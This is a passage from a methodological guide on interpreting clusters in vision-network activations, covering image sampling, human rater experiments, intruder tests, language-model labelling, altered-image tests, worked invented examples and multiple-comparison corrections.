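A random sample of members shows whether the rest fit the same description. If a quarter of the members don't fit, a random sample of 12 has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that doesn't, because the chance of missing them all is 0.75¹², or about 0.03. If only a tenth don't fit, the sample needs 29 members for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

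For graded dimensions, the researcher can sample images at several levels of the ranking. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues asked 12 people to name the dimensions of VGG-16 and showed them five rows of six images for each. The top row contained the strongest images, and the rows below came from the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles. If a name fits only the top row, it describes the extreme cases and perhaps not the dimension.

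Raters also need to see close non-members, the images just outside the cluster, because the members of the green-plants cluster would look the same whether the network grouped them by colour or as plants. If the nearest non-members are green cloths and frogs, the network separates plants from other green things, so colour alone can't explain the grouping. If they are autumn trees and dried flowers, colour is the more likely explanation.

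The images least associated with a dimension can also help. For example, two dimensions might both have pizzas, burgers and biscuits as their strongest images, all of them round foods and mostly brown or orange. If the foods with the lowest loadings on the first dimension are lettuce, green grapes and blueberries, it seems to follow colour, since grapes and blueberries are round but the wrong colour. If those on the second are baguettes, carrots and sausages, it seems to follow shape, since baguettes and carrots are the right colour but long.

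This comparison works only because all the images show food. The images with the lowest loadings in the whole collection might be lorries and lamps, which differ from a pizza in almost every way. Non-negative factorisation can also give many images a loading of exactly zero, so the "lowest" images are an arbitrary selection from a very large tie. It is better to choose images from the same category with small but positive loadings.

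Mahner, Lam and colleagues also included at most one photograph of each kind of object, so that 12 photographs of ferns couldn't fill the top of the grid. This makes broad themes easier to recognise but narrow ones harder. A dimension that represented only ferns would appear as one fern followed by 63 other things with much lower loadings, and raters might well conclude that the images had nothing in common. A second grid without the restriction would show the other ferns.

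Photographs are more useful to raters than images generated to activate a unit strongly. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used photographs in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* because people in earlier experiments had consistently found the generated images harder to interpret.

### Questions, raters and checks

Raters should not know what the researcher expects, or which layer or network a cluster comes from. A rater who knows that a cluster comes from an early layer will look for colours and textures, and will probably find some.

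It helps to let raters describe a cluster in their own words before they see any options, because the options influence what they look for. They can then choose between "semantic", "visual", "both" and "neither". Since "visual" usually includes shape, researchers should also ask whether the shared property is colour, texture, shape, background or something else.

Some grids should have answers the researcher already knows. The researcher can build a few groups by colour alone, a few by category and a few at random, then mix them with the real clusters. If raters find a theme in a third of the random groups, a theme in a real cluster is weaker evidence than it seems. If they call the colour groups "neither", they are likely to miss real colour clusters too.

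Attention checks catch people who click without reading. Mahner, Lam and colleagues told participants on one screen of their experiment exactly which answers to give, and excluded everyone who answered differently. They also included a grid of dogs, for which the expected answers were "semantic" and "both", and showed each participant one grid twice to measure consistency. The dog grid tests whether participants understand the task, but only for an easy semantic case. A grid of unrelated objects with the same fine texture would test whether people can recognise a low-level group.

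### Two rating experiments

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues asked two experts to classify dimensions derived from human judgments, from VGG-16 and from four other networks. The experts looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 81.86 per cent of the time, and a third rater decided the remaining cases. The two experts also judged whether each dimension reflected one concept, several or none that they could interpret, and agreed 90 per cent of the time.

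All the raters belonged to the researchers' laboratory, so they may have shared habits about where "visual" ends and "semantic" begins. Strangers with the same instructions might agree less. The percentages also include agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both raters had used the answers equally often but at random. Suppose each rater gave the four answers 40, 25, 25 and 10 per cent of the time. The expected agreement is 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.1², or about 0.30, and 81.86 per cent corresponds to a *κ* of 0.74. If one answer made up 80 per cent of the total and the others 10, 5 and 5, the expected agreement would be 0.66 and *κ* only 0.47. A report should therefore give the share of each answer along with the raw agreement.

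The crowd experiment by Mahner, Lam and colleagues was much larger. It covered 1,059 dimensions, one from each group of similar dimensions in the 162 networks. The researchers divided them into 71 sets of about 15 and assigned each set to eight people online. Of 570 participants, 432 passed the attention check, leaving an average of about six raters per dimension. A session had 18 grids and took about six minutes, so participants spent at most 20 seconds on each grid of 64 images, or about a third of a second per image. People can recognise a dog in that time, but they may not notice that 64 different objects have a similar texture.

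The researchers measured reliability in two ways. The first was how often a rater agreed with the majority label, which averaged 65 per cent. For the second, they repeatedly split each dimension's raters into two halves and checked whether both halves had the same majority label. For the median dimension, the halves matched in 57 per cent of the splits. The table shows how both measures varied with the majority label.

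| Majority label | Agreement of single raters with the majority (average) | Agreement between halves (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Visual | about 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Semantic | about 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The overall median of 57 per cent therefore somewhat overstates how well people agreed on the type of theme. They agreed well that a dimension had no clear theme, but when the majority saw one, the two halves typically agreed on its type in fewer than half of the splits.

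"Both" was the least stable label, and raters who rejected it had usually noticed only one of the two shared properties. When the majority chose "visual", 43 per cent of the dissenting answers were "neither". The researchers suggest that subtle textures can look like no pattern. If so, inspection underestimates low-level structure in particular, and some dimensions labelled "neither" may be texture dimensions. Clusters with that label should be checked with the texture and frequency descriptors before anyone calls them meaningless.

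### How much one person's look is worth

A single crowd rater had about a 65 per cent chance of giving the majority label. In a simple model, each person independently picks the most popular label with a probability of 0.65 and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. If ties are broken at random, a panel of three would choose the most popular label 77 per cent of the time, and a panel of six 90 per cent. Two halves of a panel of six would agree 61 per cent of the time, close to the 57 per cent that the researchers observed.

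Under the model, two single raters would also agree 46 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the two experts. Expertise and the laboratory's shared conventions could each explain part of the gap. The material also differed, because the experts' set included dimensions derived from human judgments, and most of those dimensions have a clear semantic theme.

More raters reduce random errors, but they can't correct an error that everyone makes. If the 64 strongest images all show animals while the weaker ones show cages and mesh, 60 raters who see only the strongest images will misinterpret the cluster as confidently as six would. Agreement between raters is evidence about what the displayed images share, but very weak evidence about images that nobody saw.

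For borderline clusters, the vote counts are more informative than the winning label. In the crowd experiment, all ten raters of one plant dimension chose "both", while a dimension of round objects was labelled "visual" with eight votes out of 11. Another option is to calculate the share of raters who saw something semantic and the share who saw something visual, counting "both" towards each. If five of ten people answer "both", three "semantic" and two "visual", the shares are 80 per cent for semantic and 70 per cent for visual. A few changed votes could flip the winning label from "both" to "semantic", but would shift these shares only slightly.

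Across many dimensions, the crowd's labels agreed fairly well with regressions on word embeddings and image statistics, which supports using the labels to compare large groups of dimensions. But the label of a single dimension is still unreliable when its raters are evenly split.

### The intruder test

People asked for a cluster's theme may agree on one because they feel obliged to find one. In the *intruder test*, a rater instead sees several members of a cluster and one image from elsewhere, and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. If the members share something people can recognise, the intruder should stand out.

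Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to pick the image that didn't belong from sets of six. The other five images came from an ACE cluster in 15 questions and from a group that people had labelled by hand in another 15. Participants chose correctly in 99 per cent of the ACE questions and 97 per cent of the hand-labelled ones. Guessing would give about 17 per cent.

These scores show that the clusters were coherent, but the participants never saw borderline members, because ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre. The study also doesn't report how the intruders were chosen, and they may have been easy to spot, like a piece of sky among five car wheels. Both scores were near the maximum, so the test can't show which set of groups was better.

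Finding the intruder also does not show which property the cluster members share. A piece of sky differs from a wheel in colour, texture, shape and subject, so a rater could use any of these to find it. To separate these properties, a researcher has to choose intruders that share one property with the members but not another. Among five green plants, a green cloth differs in subject and a bare oak differs in colour. Raters who find the cloth easily but overlook the oak are grouping the images by subject, while those who find the oak but overlook the cloth are grouping them by colour. If 30 raters each choose from six images, guessing would produce ten or more correct answers only about 2 per cent of the time.

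These results still describe what people see. Testing the network requires an intruder that the network places just outside the cluster. If raters can't pick out that image, the theme they see in the members isn't what separates the cluster from its surroundings. For example, if raters think a photograph of a fern belongs in the cluster but the network places it outside, the cluster depends on something other than "green plants".

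### Asking people to predict membership

A stricter task is to predict how the network will respond to a new image. Klindt and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) on units in image classifiers. Participants saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then had to decide which of two further images also activated it strongly. A vague theme such as "colourful things" rarely helps anyone choose between the two. The weakly activating images give participants a contrast that a grid of top images lacks.

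Such experiments are slow and expensive (this one cost about $12,000), so Klindt and colleagues tried to replace the participants with a program. It chose whichever of the two new images was more similar to one of the nine strongest. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations two images produce in several layers of another network trained to classify photographs. They then checked how well the program's choices agreed with the participants'.

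Agreement was moderate for two early layers of ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5), and weaker for the later layers. This is probably because people group images from late layers by subject, and LPIPS captures similarity in appearance better than similarity in meaning.

The study then defined an *interpretability index*, which is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit or direction most. A researcher can use it to rank thousands of clusters in an early layer by how alike their top images look, to help decide which ones to show to people. Because the index measures visual similarity rather than meaning, a cluster of drums and flutes would get a low score even if people clearly recognised it as musical instruments.

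In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, directions found with *k*-means were easier for the program to predict than single neurons. This was true whether the program compared images by average colour, LPIPS or category label, but the improvement was largest for colour, so "more interpretable" here mainly meant more consistent in colour. Accuracy also fell when the new images activated a unit less strongly. The most extreme images gave the clearest impression of what a unit represents, but that impression was less useful for ordinary images.

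### When the strongest images mislead

VGG-16's supposed animal dimension is the best-documented case of top images failing to show what else loads highly on a dimension, in this case cages and mesh. It is especially instructive because Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues had used two well-known visual aids to check their interpretations of the network's dimensions.

The researchers used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the image areas that contribute most to a loading. They also used an image generator to produce 100,000 random images, kept those with the highest predicted loadings on a dimension, and adjusted them step by step to raise the loadings further. The heatmaps highlighted regions that fitted people's labels, and the generated images looked like what the labels described. The mismatches appeared only when the researchers compared the dimensions with those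 derived from human judgments.

Both aids focus on what raises a loading, so they tend to confirm whatever the top images suggest. A heatmap that highlights a dog's flank fits "animal" and "fine repetitive texture" equally well. Neither aid finds images of animals with low loadings or images of other things with high loadings, which were the images that cast doubt on the label.

For each human dimension, the researchers found the network dimension that correlated with it most. They displayed the images that were high on both, then those that were high on one and low on the other. A second network dimension failed in the same way. It seemed to represent string, but it included objects that weren't string-like, while the matching human dimension contained string-like things throughout. The researchers suggest that the network's dimension may reflect thin, curved objects or some specific image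 property. Researchers without human dimensions can use category labels instead. If the theme is "animal", they can look at the animals with the lowest loadings and the non-animals with the highest.

The collection of images can create a misleading theme too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes units of a language model that seemed to encode one simple concept, judging by the sentences that activated them most in one collection of text, but a different concept in another collection. The paper attributes this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible sentences. Collections of photographs are just as selective. A unit that responds most to wheels in one collection might respond most to sunflowers and spiral staircases in another. Repeating the inspection on a second collection takes little work and would expose this.

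### When an object's name hides a texture

People quickly recognise and name familiar objects, but many textures have no common name. A rater who sees fur, feathers and scales will find it easier to write "animals" than to describe a surface of small overlapping elements. If the cluster also contains pine cones and roof tiles, "animals" is wrong, but the rater may treat those images as mistakes.

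The way the researcher shows an image can make this worse. In another part of the ACE experiments, people saw four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same category, and chose the more meaningful group. They picked the cluster 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described it in one word, a format that favours nouns. Each segment also appeared beside the photograph it came from, so a participant who saw a patch of brown fur next to a whole dog could answer "dog" without considering what the patches had in common.

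Even so, the names varied. On average, 56 per cent of the participants used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 per cent of the answers. For one cluster, 19 of the 30 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a photograph of someone from behind belongs in a cluster of people but not in a cluster of faces. Agreement on one name would not have shown which was right, because the images people saw fit both.

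Telling raters to consider the whole picture may not be enough. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a similar instruction with the odd-one-out task. They compared the choices of 276 people told to focus on the objects with those of 346 people told to focus on the entire image, using 300 sets of three photographs. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.872, close to the 0.874 expected within the object group. The instruction made no visible difference, perhaps because the object group considered the whole image anyway or because the object dominated in both groups. Cluttered scenes could give a different result.

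A more reliable method is to make the object harder to recognise. The researcher can show raters only the cropped patches that the descriptors are computed on, ask them to describe the colours and surfaces, and then show them the whole photographs. If the raters find a shared texture in the patches but no shared subject in the photographs, the cluster probably reflects low-level structure. If the patches look different from each other but the photographs all show animals, texture is a less likely explanation.

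### Language models as inspectors

A language model that accepts images can describe thousands of clusters at little cost. Mahner, Lam and colleagues gave three such models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the same grids of 64 images that people had rated, and each model described every grid. Claude Sonnet 5 and a fourth model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then read the descriptions and gave separate scores, from 0 to 1, for how much semantic and how much visual structure they mentioned. The researchers averaged the two models' scores and classified a dimension as semantic if only the semantic score exceeded 0.5, visual if only the visual score did, both if both did, and neither otherwise.

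These labels matched the human raters' majority label for 52 per cent of the dimensions. Single raters agreed with the majority 65 per cent of the time, so the models did slightly worse than a typical participant. The researchers conclude that such descriptions are informative but can't simply replace human judgments.

The scores agreed with people better than the labels did. The semantic score correlated at 0.76 with the share of raters who saw something semantic, and the visual score at 0.54 with the share who saw something visual. Turning the scores into labels with a cutoff of 0.5 discards much of this information. For example, one dimension of prepared food had a semantic score of 0.89 and a visual score of 0.49. It was labeled semantic, in agreement with eight of nine raters, but a slightly higher visual score would have changed the label to "both". The descriptions of that grid mentioned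 white plates and close-up views as well as food.

The lower correlation for visual structure suggests that the models, like people, readily name subjects but may leave out a texture that runs through all the images. The models that assigned the scores worked only from the descriptions, so they could not recover anything the descriptions omitted. A visual score from this procedure is therefore weaker evidence about whether a cluster is low-level than a descriptor computed from the pixels.

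The descriptions also show how easily a model can report an uninformative theme. For one grid, all ten human raters answered "neither" and two of the models found no common theme. The third commented that many of the images emphasised a single colourful, easily recognised subject with little clutter. This may be accurate, but it describes most photographs in THINGS, so it would also fit a random group of them.

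Giving the model non-members as well as members would help, because it could then describe how the two groups differ. The researcher should also test the description by having a person or another model use it to sort new images into members and non-members, without seeing the original grid. If the description is "prepared food" and the sorting is no better than chance, the description is wrong or too vague, even if it fits the top 64 images well.

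The same test can compare a semantic description with the simplest visual rule that fits the members. Suppose "plants" sorts 82 per cent of new images correctly and "mostly green" sorts 81 per cent. The semantic description then adds almost nothing, and the cluster shouldn't count as semantic on that basis. Images on which the two rules disagree, such as bare oaks and green cloths, are the most useful for choosing between them.

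## Reaching a verdict on a cluster

Thorough testing of a cluster produces distance ratios, a category score, retention rates and a set of votes, which often support different verdicts. Four invented clusters show how to weigh these results. Suppose *k*-means found all four in the same layer and each contains 40 photographs.

### Four invented clusters

A distance ratio below 1 means the members look more alike than random groups or, in the second row, than groups with the same mix of categories. Category agreement gives the share of members with the best-fitting label, and then that label's share of the collection. The retention rates correct for non-members that land in the cluster after the same alteration. The scrambled images keep their colours.

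| Result (all invented) | Striped things | Musical instruments | Green plants | Food on white plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual distance ratio | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Ratio with category matched | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Category agreement | 45% animals (20%) | 90% instruments (3%) | 90% plants (6%) | 95% food (10%) |
| Unique visual variance | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Unique semantic variance | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
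| Retention, phase-scrambled | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Retention, line drawings | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Retention, new background (for the food, also new plates) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Votes of ten raters | 7 visual, 2 both, 1 neither | 9 semantic, 1 both | 10 both | 8 semantic, 1 both, 1 visual |
| Verdict | Visual | Semantic | Both | Visual |

The striped cluster, which contains zebras, deckchairs, awnings and barcodes, reflects low-level visual structure. Most of its images stay in the cluster after scrambling, which preserves the strength of each frequency and orientation but makes a zebra unrecognisable. The labels also explain almost nothing that the descriptors don't, and groups with the same mix of categories look hardly more alike than random ones. Category agreement alone would misleadingly suggest an animal cluster. The cluster has 18 animals, whereas a random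 group of 40 would have about eight, and a permutation test would put this difference at *p* < 0.001. It contains so many animals because many of the striped things people photograph are animals.

The musical instruments form a semantic cluster, although the plain distance ratio alone would suggest a visual one. At 0.88, the ratio is clearly significant, since ratios for random groups of 40 vary by only about 0.03. The members do look alike, because people often photograph instruments against a plain background. But instruments picked at random from the collection look about equally alike, and 84 per cent of the members stay in the cluster when the background changes. They also stay when shown as line drawings, and a drum, a flute and a harp have too little outline in common for shape to be the obvious link. Testing lookalikes would make the verdict firmer, for example by checking that a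 banjo joins the cluster and a frying pan doesn't.

The green plant cluster is harder to judge. Being plants accounts for about two thirds of the images' visual similarity, and the rest suggests that they are greener or leafier than plants usually are. The scrambled images are still green and the drawings still show plants, but most images drop out of the cluster in both cases, so membership seems to require a combination of properties. That combination could still be purely visual, such as green with a leafy texture. To find out, the researcher needs new photographs of smooth green cacti and of green camouflage netting. If most of the cacti join the cluster and nearly all of the netting stays out, the verdict is "both", in the strong sense that membership depends on appearance and on subject. In that case, the line drawings alone would have been misleading, because their retention rate of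 0.31 is what one would expect from a colour cluster.

The fourth cluster appears to depend on round white plates, although almost every result suggests food, including eight of the ten votes. When the researcher puts the same dishes on dark wooden boards and changes the table, only 7 per cent of the photographs stay in the cluster. The other results have explanations that don't involve food. Scrambling spreads the white of the plate over the whole picture, so even a cluster based on plates would lose its members. Line drawings keep the plate's round outline. The descriptors capture a round white area poorly, so some of its effect shows up as unique semantic variance. The only early warning was the matched ratio of 0.90, which meant that these photographs look more alike than food photographs generally do.

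Removing the plates shows that food isn't enough for membership, but food may still be necessary. To test this, the researcher should also photograph keys and bars of soap on white plates. If they join the cluster, food isn't necessary. Replacing the plates with white paper discs would then show whether the network responds to tableware, which would be semantic, or just to something round and white. The verdict in the table assumes that the keys and soap join the cluster whether they are on plates or discs.

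The last two clusters resemble the real plant and food dimensions that Mahner, Lam and colleagues showed to raters. Those raters voted only on what the images have in common, so it is unknown whether the food dimension would persist if the plates in the images were changed.

### What outweighs what

Tests on altered images are stronger evidence of why a network groups certain images than measurements on unaltered ones, because an alteration can separate properties that usually occur together, such as food and plates. This holds only if the alteration worked as intended. If replacing the plates with boards left a bright halo around each dish, or if most other clusters in the layer also lost their members, the low retention rate is weak evidence that the cluster depends on plates.

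When two alterations give conflicting results, the one that produces more ordinary-looking photographs usually deserves more weight. A scrambled image may leave a cluster because the network has never processed anything like it, which is less likely for an altered image that shows a plate of pasta on a wooden board. An image staying in its cluster is also stronger evidence than an image leaving. If striped images stay after scrambling, their place in the cluster can't depend on a recognisable subject. But images of instruments that leave may still have been grouped only by their edges, which scrambling also disrupts.

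Matched comparisons are stronger evidence than unmatched ones, and unique variance is stronger evidence than total variance, because the unmatched and total figures include whatever appearance and category share. This does not hold when the matching is poor or the predictors are weak. For example, the food cluster's unique semantic share was larger than its unique visual share only because the visual descriptors did not capture the plates.

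Votes matter most for claims about what the cluster's members share. If nine out of ten people notice a property that no descriptor detects, the researcher needs a new descriptor, but the votes don't establish that the network uses that property.

### Why a persuasive image grid cannot overrule a failed alteration

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose a researcher considers "food" four times as likely as "white plates" to explain a cluster. A grid of 64 dishes on white plates is about equally likely under both explanations, since most things on plates are food. The odds therefore stay at 4 to 1, and more such images wouldn't change them. Then the dishes are shown on wooden boards instead, and only 7 per cent of the images stay in the cluster. If that result is 20 times as likely when the plates matter, the odds become 4 to 20, or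 5 to 1 in favour of the plates.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of sparse autoencoder latents that activate in the same places on nearly the same images but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. The top images for the two latents in a pair would look alike and suggest the same interpretation, which could be right for at most one of them.

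They also measured how informative such images are. They showed a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the images that activated a latent most and asked it which of two new photographs activated the latent more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the latent. Across four image collections and two networks, the language model chose correctly 61 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding images with low activations improved its accuracy by about 2 to 7 percentage points in every case.

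The researchers also turned each latent up and down and used a decoder to convert the changed activations back into pictures. Adding these pictures to the top images raised accuracy by up to 3 points in seven of the eight cases and lowered it by 3 points in the eighth. Adding contrasting images was therefore simpler and more useful for predicting activations on new photographs. However, the decoded pictures can also separate two properties that always occur together in the collection.

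A grid can also look convincing only because of the collection its images came from, as the top sentences did in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations that people can understand, that controlled experiments can test, and that allow precise changes to a model's behaviour. A grid alone can meet only the first requirement.

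### Why a lack of visual similarity is weak evidence for meaning

A small cluster may show no significant similarity in colour, edges or texture even if its members are visually similar, so a non-significant result is not enough to call a cluster semantic. The instruments' distance ratio of 0.88 lies about four standard deviations below 1 in a cluster of 40. In a cluster of ten, the ratios for random groups vary about twice as much, so 0.88 would be only about two standard deviations below 1 and could easily miss the significance threshold after a correction for multiple tests.

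A confidence interval shows how large an effect a non-significant result still allows. Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared 64 networks of four types and found no significant effect of architecture on how widely a network's dimensions recurred. They estimated that architecture explained 7 per cent of the variance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 29 per cent, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. Likewise, a distance ratio with an interval from 0.97 to 1.02 rules out all but slight similarity in the measured properties, while one from 0.80 to 1.10 rules out very little.

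Even a narrow interval covers only the measured properties. In *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, He, Hung and Cheung (2020) chose pictures of 16 animals and 16 tools so that the two categories would have similar image statistics, measured with 512 numbers for orientation and spatial frequency. In four tests, pictures from the same category were not significantly more alike than pictures from different categories (*p* = 0.16 to 0.92). Brain regions that respond more strongly to animals or tools still distinguished the two categories in scans of 20 people.

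The matching makes these statistics an unlikely explanation for the brain responses. It doesn't rule out small differences, and in all four tests the pictures from the same category were slightly more alike. The 512 numbers also don't describe details such as eyes, fur or the curve of a back. Calling a cluster semantic therefore requires positive evidence, such as members that look different but depict related things and stay in the same cluster when their appearance changes.

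### "Both" and "undecided"

"Both" is a finding about the cluster, so it needs evidence of both visual and semantic structure. The same experiment by He and colleagues gives an example from the brain. Half of the animals and tools were round and half were elongated, and the researchers filtered the pictures to keep either coarse or fine detail. Classifiers could identify the category, the shape and the level of detail from the responses of the animal and tool regions. They did best on category, and a further analysis found that each region mainly represented its preferred category. "Both, but mostly category" describes this result better than "visual" or "semantic" alone. For a cluster, the unique shares and the retention rates give a similar sense of how much each kind of structure contributes.

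"Undecided" is the right verdict when the evidence doesn't settle what a cluster reflects. This is the case when the visual and semantic explanations share nearly all the variance they explain and nobody has tested altered images, or when the results depend on an arbitrary choice such as the number of clusters. It is a mistake to call such a cluster "both" just because neither explanation has failed. If every plant in the collection is green and nothing else is, we can't determine from the statistics whether the network uses colour, subject or a combination.

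*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. It distinguishes this from estimation error, such as variation between random seeds. Another thousand photographs of green plants would reduce the estimation error but would not help us choose between the explanations.

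### Testing many clusters at once

A layer may have a thousand clusters. Suppose that the features within 100 of them are really similar in colour, and those within the other 900 are not. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 45 of the 900 will pass the test by chance. If 90 of the 100 real colour clusters also pass, a third of the 135 that pass are false positives.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods, without a correction for the number of tests, found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence was positive or negative.

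The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false results among those that pass a test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level *q*, such as 0.05. The researcher sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k* / *m*) · *q*

The results at that rank and all those above it in the list pass. Here are five invented clusters with *q* = 0.05.

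| Rank | *p*-value | Threshold | At or below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 3, so the first three clusters pass, including the second, which missed its own threshold. The expected number of errors explains why. If none of the five clusters had real similarity, a cutoff of 0.028 would let through 5 × 0.028 = 0.14 of them on average. Three pass, and 0.14 / 3 is just under 5 per cent. A cutoff of 0.045 would admit a fourth cluster, but the ratio would then be 0.225 / 4, or 5.6 per cent, which is too high. Without correction, four clusters would pass. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every *p*-value with 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, would accept only the first.

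The procedure is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but tests on clusters from one layer may not meet this condition because the clusters compete for the same images. A more cautious version, valid under any dependence, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For five tests the divisor is about 2.28, and only the first cluster would pass.

Permutation tests need enough random groups for this. With 1,000 groups, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.001. Among 1,000 clusters, at least 20 would have to reach that value before any could pass at it. If ten clusters reach it and the rest are far from significant, all ten fail, however strong their similarity. Using more random groups would solve this by lowering the smallest possible *p*-value.

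Correcting for multiple comparisons can also bias the verdicts. A stricter correction makes the visual test harder to pass, so if "semantic" means passing the category test and failing the visual one, some clusters will count as semantic only because the correction was stricter. Researchers can avoid this by basing the classes on effect sizes. For example, they could require a matched distance ratio below 0.9 for visual structure, and count a cluster as undecided when the interval around its ratio includes 0.9.

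Another reason to report effect sizes beside *p*-values is that a large difference can miss significance in a small sample. Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared ten networks trained without labels by two kinds of method. The two groups differed by about 1.8 standard deviations in how widely their dimensions recurred, which is a very large difference, but the corrected *p*-value was 0.065. It would be wrong to call this "no difference", though with only ten networks the size of the difference is uncertain.

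Correcting for multiple tests does not replace the comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that correction removes only the easy false positives. In the harder cases, an effect is much larger than expected by chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

### Shares instead of chosen examples

A report should give the share of clusters in each class, including "neither" and "undecided". A few convincing examples of semantic or visual clusters are easy to find among a thousand, and they don't show how common each type is. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues classified every dimension in this way and found that about 7 per cent of the dimensions from human judgments were unclear, slightly less than for VGG-16.

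If altering images for every cluster would take too long, a random sample is enough, provided the report gives the uncertainty of the estimate. For example, if 30 of 100 randomly chosen clusters are semantic, the share of semantic clusters in the whole layer is probably between 22 and 40 per cent.

Examples are still useful, but researchers should choose them by a rule. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026), a study that uses brain scans to retrieve the pictures people saw, sorted its pictures into 40 clusters and ranked the clusters by retrieval accuracy. It displayed every fourth cluster, starting with the best, and published all 40 in a supplement. Someone studying a vision network could rank clusters by the difference between their unique semantic and visual shares, then display and publish them in the same way.

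### What a report should state

A reader can check a verdict if the report states:

- Whether the verdict describes what the members share or explains why the network groups them.
- The network, layer, pooling, normalisation, distance measure and clustering algorithm, with the number of clusters and the share of images left out as noise.
- The image collection, and whether the result holds on a second one. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that the choice of images strongly affects such explanations and concluded that they apply only to images of the same kind.
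- How stable the clusters were, and how many the researcher rejected as unstable.
- The descriptors and labels, which of them the researcher chose before looking at the members, and whether they describe patches or whole photographs.
- Each cluster's size, distance ratios and category agreement, with the label's share of the collection and an interval for each estimate.
- The unique and shared variance, calculated on images outside the fit.
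- The same measurements for raw pixels and an untrained network.
- Every alteration the researcher tried, with sample images, the retention rate, the rate at which non-members landed in the cluster, and where the departing members went.
- The number of raters, the images and instructions they received, and all the votes, including those for grids with known answers.
- The number of tests, the correction, and the number of random groups behind each *p*-value.
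- The rule that turned these results into verdicts, and whether the researcher fixed it in advance.
- The share of clusters in each class, and the rule for choosing the examples.
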